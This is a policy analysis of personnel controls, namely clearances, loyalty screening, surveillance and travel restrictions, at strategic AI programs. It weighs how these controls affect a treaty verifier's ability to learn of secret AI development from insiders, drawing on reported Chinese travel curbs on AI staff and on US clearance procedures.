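# Personnel controls that suppress defection from strategic AI programs

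## Why insiders matter for detecting a secret AI program, and how they are controlled

Personnel controls are measures a government or company applies to the people working on a sensitive project, rather than to its data or buildings. The main ones are security clearances, loyalty screening, staff surveillance and travel restrictions. Nuclear weapons programs relied on them throughout the Cold War. Since 2025, reports have described them at leading Chinese AI companies, and American companies have tightened their own rules.

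Insiders in a strategic AI program matter most to people outside it. Such a program is an AI development effort that a state treats as important to its security, whether a government or a company runs it. Some of these programs may be secret, or may secretly break rules that their government has agreed to. A verifier is any person or body outside the program that tries to find out, such as a treaty inspector or an intelligence analyst. The verifier can look for the hardware or hope to hear from an insider, meaning anyone whose work gives them knowledge that would help reveal the program. Insiders include the electrician who wired the building and the clerk who shipped the cooling units, as well as the lead researcher.

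### Why looking for hardware is not enough

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a large cluster of them is hard to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more. That is the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the field's unit of computing power. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At a tenth of the size, its chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and at a hundredth, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. These estimates assume the operator is not trying to hide the site. If the operator is, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

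*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares the seabed, old mines and ordinary industrial buildings as hiding places, and finds that ordinary buildings are the easiest to use. Equipment arrives in normal shipments, and staff come and go without attracting attention.

An operator could also split the work among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Such a site stands out if it has its own electricity meter, but not if it shares one with a factory that uses five times as much power. Inspectors would then have to visit in person. In many of the paper's scenarios, that means roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety regulator makes now. The method also needs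 the utilities' data, which a state running a secret AI program is unlikely to hand over.

Sales records help account for AI chips, but they leave many untraced. The public catalog that Koopmanschap and Barten consulted, which aimed to cover only large facilities, located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Analysts could trace far more to an owner, but on the order of a million remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's computing power. Much of this trade serves ordinary commercial buyers rather than a secret program, but very large stocks can evidently move without a reliable record. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposed agreement between the United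 States and China, gives a more hopeful figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million untracked.

AI research leaves less evidence than training does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for each of around half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known language models. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than the covert weapons programs of the past, because its only inputs with much physical presence are chips and data centers.

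Nuclear inspectors needed human sources even though they could look for radioactive material. According to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the early safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors came to depend on national intelligence agencies for tips about secret sites, and Baker lists the agencies' human sources as "whistleblowers, spies, and loose-lipped accomplices." The strengthened system that followed has had no known major failure.

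*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists the people who would know about a hidden AI cluster: the researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered the work, the construction, maintenance and security crews, the suppliers of chips and energy, and the finance, procurement and legal staff. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, not counting the builders and suppliers. Concealment can add more, since a disguised or underground data center takes more accomplices than a plain one, and a state that puts its data center underwater has to hire one of the few firms that know how.

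Human sources are useful mainly because some of the steps that shrink a program's physical trace increase the number of people who know about it. This does not always hold. A small site employs few people, and projects may need fewer as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be needed, including leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

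### Three ways of learning from people

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to catch violations on its own. Three are technical and involve the chips or devices attached to them. The other three are personnel-based and rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

Whistleblower programs are formal channels for employees to privately report a narrow class of violations to the verifier. In the version Baker and colleagues favor, the monitored state cooperates, and employees may check some of their employer's declarations against what they know from their own work. So an engineer who has never heard of a secret project may still notice that the declared number of chips is wrong.

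In interviews, the verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies. Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee can expose a violation without meaning to. But accomplices can rehearse a story, and no existing technology reliably detects lies.

National intelligence activities include recruiting human sources, intercepting communications and breaking into computers. They can work without the cooperation of the suspected state, which makes them the most likely source of evidence about a program whose existence is in doubt. A verifier could also run a whistleblower program without that cooperation, but would lose the regular contact with employees that makes it effective. Intelligence findings are harder to use in public because other countries cannot easily check what an agency tells them, and documents from a rival's spies may be forgeries.

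All three will be available soon because they need no new hardware, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable they are. Their reliability depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, both of which a violator can influence. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might confine the violation to "a small group of well-vetted and surveilled individuals," possibly for security reasons. They mention countermeasures, but leave open whether any incentive to report would overcome a determined effort to secure workers' loyalty and tell each of them only what the job requires.

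A frontier-scale AI project that has to build a data center will struggle to keep its group of insiders small. When the group has to be large, managers can rely on vetting and surveillance instead, and the remaining risk of defection depends on how well those measures work.

### Who the informants are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) groups spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews under human intelligence. It is better to judge personnel controls separately for each kind of informant, because a measure that silences one may have little effect on another.

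A whistleblower decides independently to report, usually because they object to the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect whistleblowers in AI, which is that people inside a clandestine training run may be afraid of what they are building. A whistleblower has to recognize that the work breaks a rule, know where to report it, and believe that reporting will not end in prison.

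A recruited source passes secrets to a foreign intelligence officer, often for years, while staying in the job. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, uses "espionage" in this strict sense, to mean the collection of secret information by officers from foreign agents. The source may act from conviction, for money or out of a grievance. The source must stay in contact with the officer, and the article raises the possibility that counterintelligence services will use AI to predict where officers will hold their meetings.

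Payment makes whistleblowing harder to distinguish from defection. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could compensate legitimate whistleblowers, but concede that other governments may see this as paying citizens to defect.

After leaving the program and the country, an emigrant can tell a government, a journalist or a new colleague what the old job involved. Many who do so will not have planned to when they left. The former employer's cameras can no longer catch them, though fear for relatives at home might still keep them quiet. Their knowledge also becomes outdated, which is a serious limit in a field that changes every few months.

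People can leak information unintentionally, for example by describing a cluster too precisely at a conference or listing a project on a résumé. Having fewer outsiders to talk to does more to prevent these leaks than threats of punishment, because the person does not realize they are doing anything punishable.

For a verifier, defection is most usefully defined as an insider deliberately passing knowledge about the program to outsiders, whether or not they leave the country. This includes whistleblowers, recruited sources and emigrants who choose to tell, but not someone who carelessly reveals information in a conference talk. All of these people contribute to the informant signal, which is the evidence a verifier can expect from insiders if a program exists, including anything that can be inferred from their silence.

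### What each control acts on

Knowledge of the program gets out deliberately only if someone inside it has a reason to tell, dares to act, and reaches a listener. The four kinds of control interfere with different parts of this process.

Clearances and loyalty screening determine who joins the program. A security clearance is an official decision, made after an investigation, that a person may receive secret information. Investigators typically look for weaknesses that a foreign service could exploit, such as debts or undisclosed foreign contacts. Loyalty screening assesses a person's allegiance by looking at their political record, family abroad, and attitude to the state or the company. An employer can do this informally, without a clearance system. Both methods turn away some of the people most likely to object or to sell secrets, before those people learn anything sensitive.

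Surveillance affects what insiders dare to do. It covers monitoring of work devices, messages and movements, as well as continuous vetting, the automated checking of cleared staff between formal reinvestigations. Much of its effect comes from insiders' belief that they are being watched, so an engineer who thinks someone reads the logs will act accordingly even if nobody does. Encryption only partly solves this. Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools for secure communication do not protect a person who is on camera or whose computer is already compromised.

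Travel restrictions limit whom insiders can reach. Exit control is any rule or practice that requires permission to leave a country or prevents leaving. Passport custody, which is milder in form, means that the employer or an agency holds staff passports, so staff need its consent to travel abroad. Either can stop someone from emigrating. Both can also keep staff from foreign conferences and holidays, where an intelligence officer might approach them or they might reveal too much. Neither stops insiders from sending messages from home, which surveillance is meant to address.

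A program may require a security clearance for every researcher without ever vetting the people who deliver its electrical transformers.

### Innocent reasons for strict controls

An organization that watches its staff this closely usually has something to hide, but it is usually a trade secret.

The most obvious reason to control insiders is to prevent theft. A trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can be copied, and a rival with a copy avoids most of the cost of development. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that American companies with products on public sale have invested heavily in insider-threat programs to protect their weights (CNAS 2026).

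Foreign espionage gives governments a reason to press for staff screening whether or not any lab has a hidden project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI lab in the United States. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim, but US security officials who believe it will want tighter vetting, as will Chinese officials who believe the United States has penetrated their labs.

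Preventing poaching is another reason to control AI personnel. In 2026 the Chinese authorities blocked the sale of Manus, an AI startup that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. A consultant quoted in The Spectator Australia interpreted the decision to mean that "Chinese AI talent and technology are not for sale to American companies." A government that takes this view has reason to keep engineers in the country even if they only know how to build a commercial product.

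Officials may also fear that another country will detain their specialists. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States. After such an arrest, advising senior staff not to travel is partly a way to protect them.

An organization with a secret program would have all of these motives too, so an organization's stated reasons for restricting its people do little to show whether it has such a program. It is more useful to know how common the control is among organizations without one.

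### Updating by likelihood ratio

The base rate enters the reasoning through the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an observation if the program exists, divided by its probability if the program does not exist. An observation with a ratio above 1 is an indicator, an observable fact that is more likely with a program than without one. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

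Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company runs a secret program. The analyst then learns that the company holds its engineers' passports. If 60% of organizations with a secret program would do this, and 20% of comparable organizations without one would, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to about 43%. The figures in this example are invented.

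Now suppose that fear of poaching has made passport custody more common, and 40% of the innocent organizations do it too. The ratio falls to 1.5, the odds to 1.5 to 4, and the probability to about 27%, even though nothing about the company has changed.

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent given the presence or absence of a program. Passport custody and a ban on foreign conferences may both follow from a single decision by a security office, in which case multiplying a ratio for each would count the same evidence twice.

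Hearing from no informants is also evidence. If a secret program would probably have produced an informant by now, silence has a likelihood ratio below 1 and lowers the odds that the program exists. Effective personnel controls move that ratio back toward 1, because they make silence likely whether or not the program exists.

An analyst who finds strict personnel controls at an AI organization therefore has to judge how much the insiders' silence is still evidence against a secret program, and whether the controls themselves are evidence for one.

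## Establishing what controls are in force: Chinese AI companies, 2025 to 2026

An observer needs to know which controls exist, who imposes them and whom they bind before making either judgment. For Chinese AI companies, most of the public evidence comes from five news reports, all of which rely on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal and The Information, a technology news site, published one each in early 2025. In 2026 the Financial Times published one and Bloomberg published two. Many other outlets have retold these reports, sometimes changing who did what. A retelling adds no evidence unless its reporter found a new source. Published law is easier to check because anyone can read it.

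### Advice to avoid the United States, February 2025

On February 28, 2025, the Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, summarized the article for Reuters and described the sources only as people familiar with the matter, without saying how many there were. Executives in AI and other strategic industries, such as robotics, were to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

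This was advice with a reporting duty attached. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, another summary of the Journal's article, adds that the authorities had not banned travel outright and that the directives had gone out in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where the technology company Alibaba and the AI startup DeepSeek are headquartered. The directives could have come from one central instruction passed down through local offices, or from local officials acting on their own. Neither summary names an agency.

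The Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that the founder of another major AI startup canceled a visit to the United States in 2024. In Timsina's account, only the canceled visit followed instructions from Beijing. Founders decline summit invitations for many reasons, so Liang's absence is weak evidence of a control.

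For a verifier, the debriefing may matter more than the advice, because a researcher who expects to account for every meeting has a reason to avoid some of them, even in a country where nobody is watching. The summaries do not describe what happened to people who ignored the advice or left a meeting out of their account. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

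### Passports at DeepSeek, March 2025

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Two months later, The Information cited three people familiar with the company in reporting that its executives had forbidden some of the staff who develop its models to travel abroad freely. It cited two other people in reporting that Zhejiang's provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

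According to NDTV and Firstpost, which both retell The Information's reporting, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, mainly in research and development. Neither outlet makes clear how many of the three sources described this.

Some outlets changed the story as they repeated it. Asia Business Daily reported in *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, although the same article names High-Flyer as the holder. NDTV described the screening of investors before a meeting as a direct government role in deciding who could invest. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* was more careful, noting that nobody had confirmed whether the restrictions came from DeepSeek's management or from the state,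 and that the number of affected employees was unknown.

The Decoder also reported that DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200. The restrictions covered only some of the people working on models, so the best-documented case of passport custody at a Chinese AI company involves at most 130 people and probably far fewer.

It matters whether the order came from the company or the state, because an employee can escape a company's order by resigning, at least if the company then returns the passport, while a state order can still apply in the employee's next job. The company may also have acted on a hint from an official, which would look the same to an outsider as its executives acting alone.

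### Prior approval at private companies, May 2026

Bloomberg reported on May 26, 2026, that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling overseas. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries Bloomberg's text. Bloomberg again cites "people familiar with the matter," without saying how many. They said officials had informed a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives of the requirement.

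The requirement goes further than the 2025 advice because it covers overseas travel in general, not only travel to the United States and its allies, and because travelers need permission, where previously they only had to report the trip. Bloomberg's sources said some private-sector engineers had already had to report their travel plans for some time, without necessarily needing approval. Their account matches what the Journal had described 15 months earlier and is the closest thing in the record to confirmation by a second outlet, although the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

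Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by judging how important each person is to the country, rather than by rank or employer, so an observer cannot tell from a job title whether a particular engineer needs approval. Bloomberg said it was unclear how broadly the curbs would apply across the industry and which other roles they might later cover. It mentioned founders, researchers and executives, but not the construction crews, chip suppliers and procurement clerks who would also know about a hidden data center.

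Bloomberg also gave no figure for how often officials refuse, which makes it hard to estimate how many insiders can still talk to someone abroad. If officials approve 95% of requests, most people on the list can still attend a foreign conference, though they might be more careful about whom they meet there, whereas a 5% approval rate would make the requirement close to an exit ban.

No official has confirmed the report. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer a faxed request for comment, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

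The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* is a misleading retelling of a Bloomberg report. It says Bloomberg reported that top researchers at private companies were surrendering their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises, where it is an established practice for senior executives. It also dates the DeepSeek case to "earlier this year" when it was from the year before, which makes an expansion over 14 months look as if it took two months. Its figure of several thousand affected researchers does not appear in Bloomberg's report. An analyst who relied on this article would record passport custody at Alibaba, for which there is no reported evidence.

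### Spouses and children, September 2026

On September 28, 2026, Bloomberg reported that certain executives at AI and chip companies, whose work officials considered vital to national security, had learned that their spouses and children now also needed permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, two people told Bloomberg that government agencies had notified several specialists. The officials reportedly planned to add more people over time.

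黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, repeats Bloomberg's cautions that the measures did not stop all of the restricted people and their families from leaving, and that it was unclear whether every restricted person's family faced the same rule. The firm part of Bloomberg's report is therefore only that two sources say several people received a notice.

One outlet, Sing Tao Daily, found a new source. Its article *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) quotes an unnamed executive at a well-known AI chip company in mainland China. Staff there with access to classified information, including the executive, had faced exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. But the executive's spouse and children could still leave, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual. The executive is the only such employee the article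 quotes, and this account contradicts its headline, which says that the families of staff with access to classified information need approval to leave.

The executive's account is compatible with Bloomberg's, since Bloomberg wrote about only certain executives, but it shows that the family requirement was not universal at the end of September. It also suggests that some of the apparently new policy predates the coverage. If a chip company's classified staff needed permission years ago, the reports of 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect journalists discovering an existing practice as it spread to better-known companies.

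*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), another Newtalk article, retold the story on October 1. It added a guess, attributed to unnamed outside observers, that the government's stated concern for the families' safety was a pretext for stopping whole families from fleeing. It also noted that older restrictions on university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state enterprises had sometimes applied to relatives. Extending controls to families would therefore follow a precedent from the state sector.

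### What the published law covers

Coverage of these reports tends to merge three kinds of control. A company can hold its staff's passports and order them not to travel. Officials can tell selected people that they need permission to travel, without publishing any rule. A published law can give border officers the power to stop someone. An observer should distinguish these controls because they bind different people, leave different evidence and end in different ways.

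Journalists most often connect the travel curbs to a set of rules from the State Council, China's cabinet. According to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026), a State Council meeting approved the 19 articles on June 29, 2026, and Premier Li Qiang signed them on July 22 as Decree No. 841. The government published them on July 31, and they took effect on September 15. Bloomberg had described the approval requirement in May, more than two months before publication, so the rules cannot have created it.

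Nor do they contain it. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a bilingual version from a newsletter on China, prints the Chinese text of the early articles beside an edited machine translation. Article 4 sets out when the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving:

- *Document fraud and illegal crossings.* If someone has received administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, immigration authorities may ban them from leaving for six months to three years after the penalty ends.
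- *Offenses abroad.* If someone breaks the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests, a State Council department or the person's provincial government may ban them from leaving for six months to three years after their return.
- *Technology violations.* If someone violates rules on export control, technology import and export or similar matters, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, the commerce ministry or another State Council department may ban them from leaving. The article sets no time limit.

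The provision on technology violations is the one that matters for AI companies. All three grounds require the person to have done something wrong. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the decree does not create a completely new exit approval system. On this reading, Article 4 does not cover an engineer whom officials consider important but who has broken no rule, or the engineer's spouse and children. 吳 nevertheless presents the decree as the legal basis for the tighter curbs that followed, without mentioning the requirement of a violation.

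CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese organization that advises on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly. It treats the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who might endanger national security, even if they have not broken a specific law such as the export control rules. The wording favors Song and Guan's narrower reading, but the two readings may differ little in practice, because the Chinese phrase for the rules a person might violate is open-ended and a ministry has to find only that the violation "may" endanger technological security.

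People can also easily violate technology rules by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversation could count as transferring controlled technology across the border. An engineer who explains a controlled training method over dinner in Singapore might face a ban of unlimited length after returning home. The two lawyers recommend that, before core technical staff travel, companies set written limits on what they may discuss. They also recommend that companies review the plans of anyone leaving for a foreign competitor. A company that follows this advice will restrict its staff to comply with the law, and an outsider may find it hard to tell those restrictions from ones that protect a secret project.

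Article 3 also lets immigration officers question travelers about their reasons for leaving and demand documents and electronic data. Officers can refuse exit to anyone who gives a false answer, so a traveler who describes a job interview as a holiday risks being stopped. Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons and the ways to appeal, but the authority may skip this notice when national security or a criminal investigation is at stake. Some people may therefore learn of their ban only at the airport, and nobody outside the government can estimate the number of bans by counting notices.

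Officials have tried to calm fears about the decree. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, lists protecting travelers' lawful rights among the decree's aims. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, stated that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). That statement describes Article 4 fairly, and better than AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), which refers to "sweeping travel restrictions on its citizens". But it neither confirms nor denies the approval requirement in Bloomberg's reports, which applies to people who are not accused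 of anything.

An older law, the State Secrets Law, fits the approval requirement much better. China revised it in February 2024, effective that May. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *China further enhances state secrets protection*, people with access to state secrets need approval before they travel abroad. After they leave the job, the law restricts their travel and their choice of new work for a set period. CISTEC's *中華人民共和国保守国家秘密法の改正について* (2024) traces these rules, now in Articles 45 and 46, to Articles 37 and 38 of the previous version, which dates from 2010, so the requirement long predates the current competition over AI. A regulation that took effect in September 2024 refined the duties of staff before, during and after a classified post, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

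This law applies to people because of the information they can access. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), an English translation, defines state secrets as matters vital to national security and interests that officials have identified by a legal procedure and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. A company's commercial secrets do not qualify, however valuable. The law plainly covers the chip executive in Sing Tao's article and may cover the people on Bloomberg's list. If officials have placed the people on that list in classified posts, the approval requirement has a basis in published law and will continue after they leave their jobs. Otherwise, it depends on officials' ability to make trouble for anyone who disobeys.

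The difference also matters at the border. Song and Guan, discussing public officials, distinguish an employer's approval procedures and custody of documents from a formal exit restriction, which exists only once a competent authority has made a decision and notified the immigration service. By the same logic, an AI researcher who has only heard that permission is necessary and still has a passport could probably board a plane. The consequences would come later, for the researcher's career, company or relatives. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, has far less legal power than a ministry, but its custody of passports is more effective against an impulsive departure.

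### The Manus founders

The clearest case of people unable to leave China involves an investigation and two co-founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both worked from Singapore.

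Officials questioned the two Manus co-founders about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which had three sources. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) adds that both could still travel within China.

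In April the government ordered the parties to undo the deal. 黃 reports that Meta has since begun separating the two companies' operations and data systems, which it would need to do only if the purchase had gone ahead, although some outlets, including the Associated Press, say China blocked the acquisition. 黃 and the Associated Press both wrote about the case again in September, but neither mentioned whether the founders could leave by then.

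The bans came about six months before the new exit rules took effect. CISTEC's note connects the two and treats Article 4 of the rules as a clear legal basis for bans like these. That may be right for future cases, but the alleged violation concerned foreign investment, which Article 4 does not name, so it would have to fall under the article's "other" rules. The government did not need the new rules to act in March, because China's exit and entry law already provided for such restrictions, as Song and Guan point out.

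Bloomberg's sources said in May that the travel curbs and the Manus affair were not necessarily linked, and 黃 notes that there is still no evidence that the affair led to the curbs. The reporting duty and the DeepSeek restrictions are also older than the Manus deal.

The Manus case, unlike the other reports, shows that controls can reach people who have already emigrated. Xiao and Ji had left China, but lost their freedom to travel because they went back for a meeting. A researcher who has moved abroad but still has parents, property or a business in China may keep quiet because of what might happen on the next visit. Counting every emigrant as free to talk will therefore overestimate the informant signal.

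### Which motives fit the controls

No official has published a reason for the approval requirement. Public accounts of the motives come from anonymous sources describing officials' concerns and from journalists' inferences. Readers can still compare each proposed motive with the design of the controls.

The Journal's sources described a fear that the United States might detain Chinese executives as bargaining chips, as Beijing believes happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei. That fear explains why the 2025 advice singled out the United States and its allies. It does much less to explain why travel to any country would require approval, or why High-Flyer would hold the passports of engineers whom few foreign governments have heard of. The timing is another small reason to doubt this explanation. Sing Tao reports that China and the United States held their first formal discussion of AI on September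 20, 2026, during trade talks in New York. News of the extension to families came eight days later. If fear of detention were the main motive, improved relations should have slowed the curbs, although the agencies may have notified people before the talks began.

Concern about leaks fits more of the evidence. The Journal's sources said that officials worried about experts revealing confidential information on China's progress. That would account for the debriefings, which show officials whom a traveler has met, and for restrictions that apply whatever the destination. The Decoder mentions a related worry, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, which is the obvious explanation for screening DeepSeek's investors and undoing the Manus deal. Concern about leaks explains the controls on families less well. According to 吳, officials think technology could leave the country through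 a close relative, but a traveling spouse rarely has the technical knowledge to pass on.

Of these controls, the family requirement makes the most sense as a way to keep talent, because an engineer whose children cannot leave is unlikely to accept a job in California. It would also discourage leaks, because an engineer traveling alone has to think about family at home before speaking to a foreign official.

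If the policy is meant to keep talent, it could have the opposite effect. Bloomberg pointed out that it could make recruitment harder for Chinese AI companies and push ambitious engineers to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Those who leave early will not know much about advanced projects, so a verifier could have more emigrants to talk to but learn less from each.

### The controls and the evidence for them

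The ratings below count each original report as one piece of evidence, however many outlets repeated it. The two laws certainly grant the power, but it is uncertain whether it has been used against AI staff.

| Control | Who imposes it | Whom it covers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States and its allies, with reports before and after trips | Chinese authorities; agency unnamed | Leading executives and researchers in AI and other strategic industries | Moderate. The Journal gave no number of sources in Timsina's account; Bloomberg later described a similar reporting duty |
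| Bar on free foreign travel | DeepSeek's executives; any state role unconfirmed | Some model developers, from a staff of about 130 | Moderate. The Information had three sources |
| Passport custody | High-Flyer | Key DeepSeek staff, mainly in research and development | Moderate to weak. One original report; number of sources for this detail unclear |
| Prior approval for foreign travel | Government agencies | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Moderate. One Bloomberg report, carried by ThePrint; Reuters could not immediately verify it |
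| Prior approval for spouses and children | Government agencies | Families of some AI and chip executives | Weak to moderate. Two sources in one Bloomberg report; the family of Sing Tao Daily's chip executive is exempt |
| Exit bans on Manus's co-founders | Chinese authorities, after a meeting with the planning agency | Two named people | Fairly strong for March 2026, with three sources; current status unclear |
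| Exit ban for technology violations | Commerce ministry and other State Council departments | Citizens whose violations may endanger industrial or technological security | Certain as a legal power since September 15, 2026; use against AI staff unknown |
| Travel approval for people with access to state secrets, with limits after they leave the job | Authorities acting under the State Secrets Law | Anyone in a classified post | Certain as law; one chip executive describes it in practice; number of AI staff covered unknown |

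## Judging what clearances and loyalty screening filter out

China's State Secrets Law requires officials to review people before giving them classified posts, and demands good political character and good conduct. Little is publicly known about how officials carry out that review at an AI company. The American procedure is far better documented, because the US government publishes its forms and standards, and researchers have spent decades studying people who passed the checks and later gave secrets away. An observer can learn from that record which potential informants screening tends to remove, and then ask how far the findings apply in other countries.

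### How an American gets a security clearance

To apply for a US clearance, a person needs a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a particular job. The applicant then completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of well over 100 pages on homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime, but a determined spy will lie anyway, so the form probably has more effect on people it discourages from applying. Some of them have debts or a drug habit. Others dislike giving the government so much personal information, and a verifier might have found good whistleblowers among this second group.

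Investigators then check the answers, mostly on behalf of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. For a Secret clearance they rely mainly on records. For Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. A standard check takes months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Investigators can catch someone whose debts or foreign contacts have left a record, or whose acquaintances are willing to talk. They are much less likely to catch someone whom a foreign service recruited quietly and told to live an ordinary life. The agency has begun using AI to make small decisions, which the AI then passes up to a human, according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). Faster checks would help a company vet a large staff, but they would still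 draw on much the same evidence.

An official called an adjudicator compares the results with 13 guidelines, which the government set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 in 2017. They bear on different kinds of informant:

- *Allegiance.* Adjudicators look for support for sabotage, terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government. This can stop an ideological spy whose sympathies are on record.
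- *Foreign influence and foreign preference.* Relatives, property or business interests abroad can count against an applicant, as can conduct that favors another country. These guidelines exclude some people whom a foreign service could pressure, and also some who would eventually have emigrated.
- *Finances.* Heavy debts or unexplained wealth may point to someone who would sell secrets, or already does.
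- *Personal conduct.* This covers dishonesty, including false answers during the clearance process itself.
- *Handling of protected information and use of information technology.* A record of breaking the rules may identify a careless talker, though a first-time applicant seldom has one.

The other six guidelines concern sexual behavior, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct and outside activities. Adjudicators use them to judge whether a person is reliable and whether they could be blackmailed.

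Few of these problems disqualify anyone automatically. Adjudicators consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and what the applicant has done about it, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. Applicants they turn down can usually appeal. Most agencies deny only a few percent of the cases they decide, so formal denials remove a small part of the workforce. Nobody knows how many more people the process discourages from applying.

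The last step, continuous vetting, draws on criminal, credit and other records, and has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years. An initial check could not have found Aldrich Ames's motive for spying. He joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money after a divorce. Automated credit checks might have flagged his debts, and perhaps also the $540,000 house he later bought with cash. But a credit check can't detect that someone has decided a program is immoral.

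### Why a loyal objector can pass

Officials who screen people for clearances look for foreign ties, debts and deceit. Someone who joins a program out of patriotism and objects to it on conscience five years later may have had none of these when they were screened. They told the truth about being loyal, and may still consider themselves loyal when they report the program.

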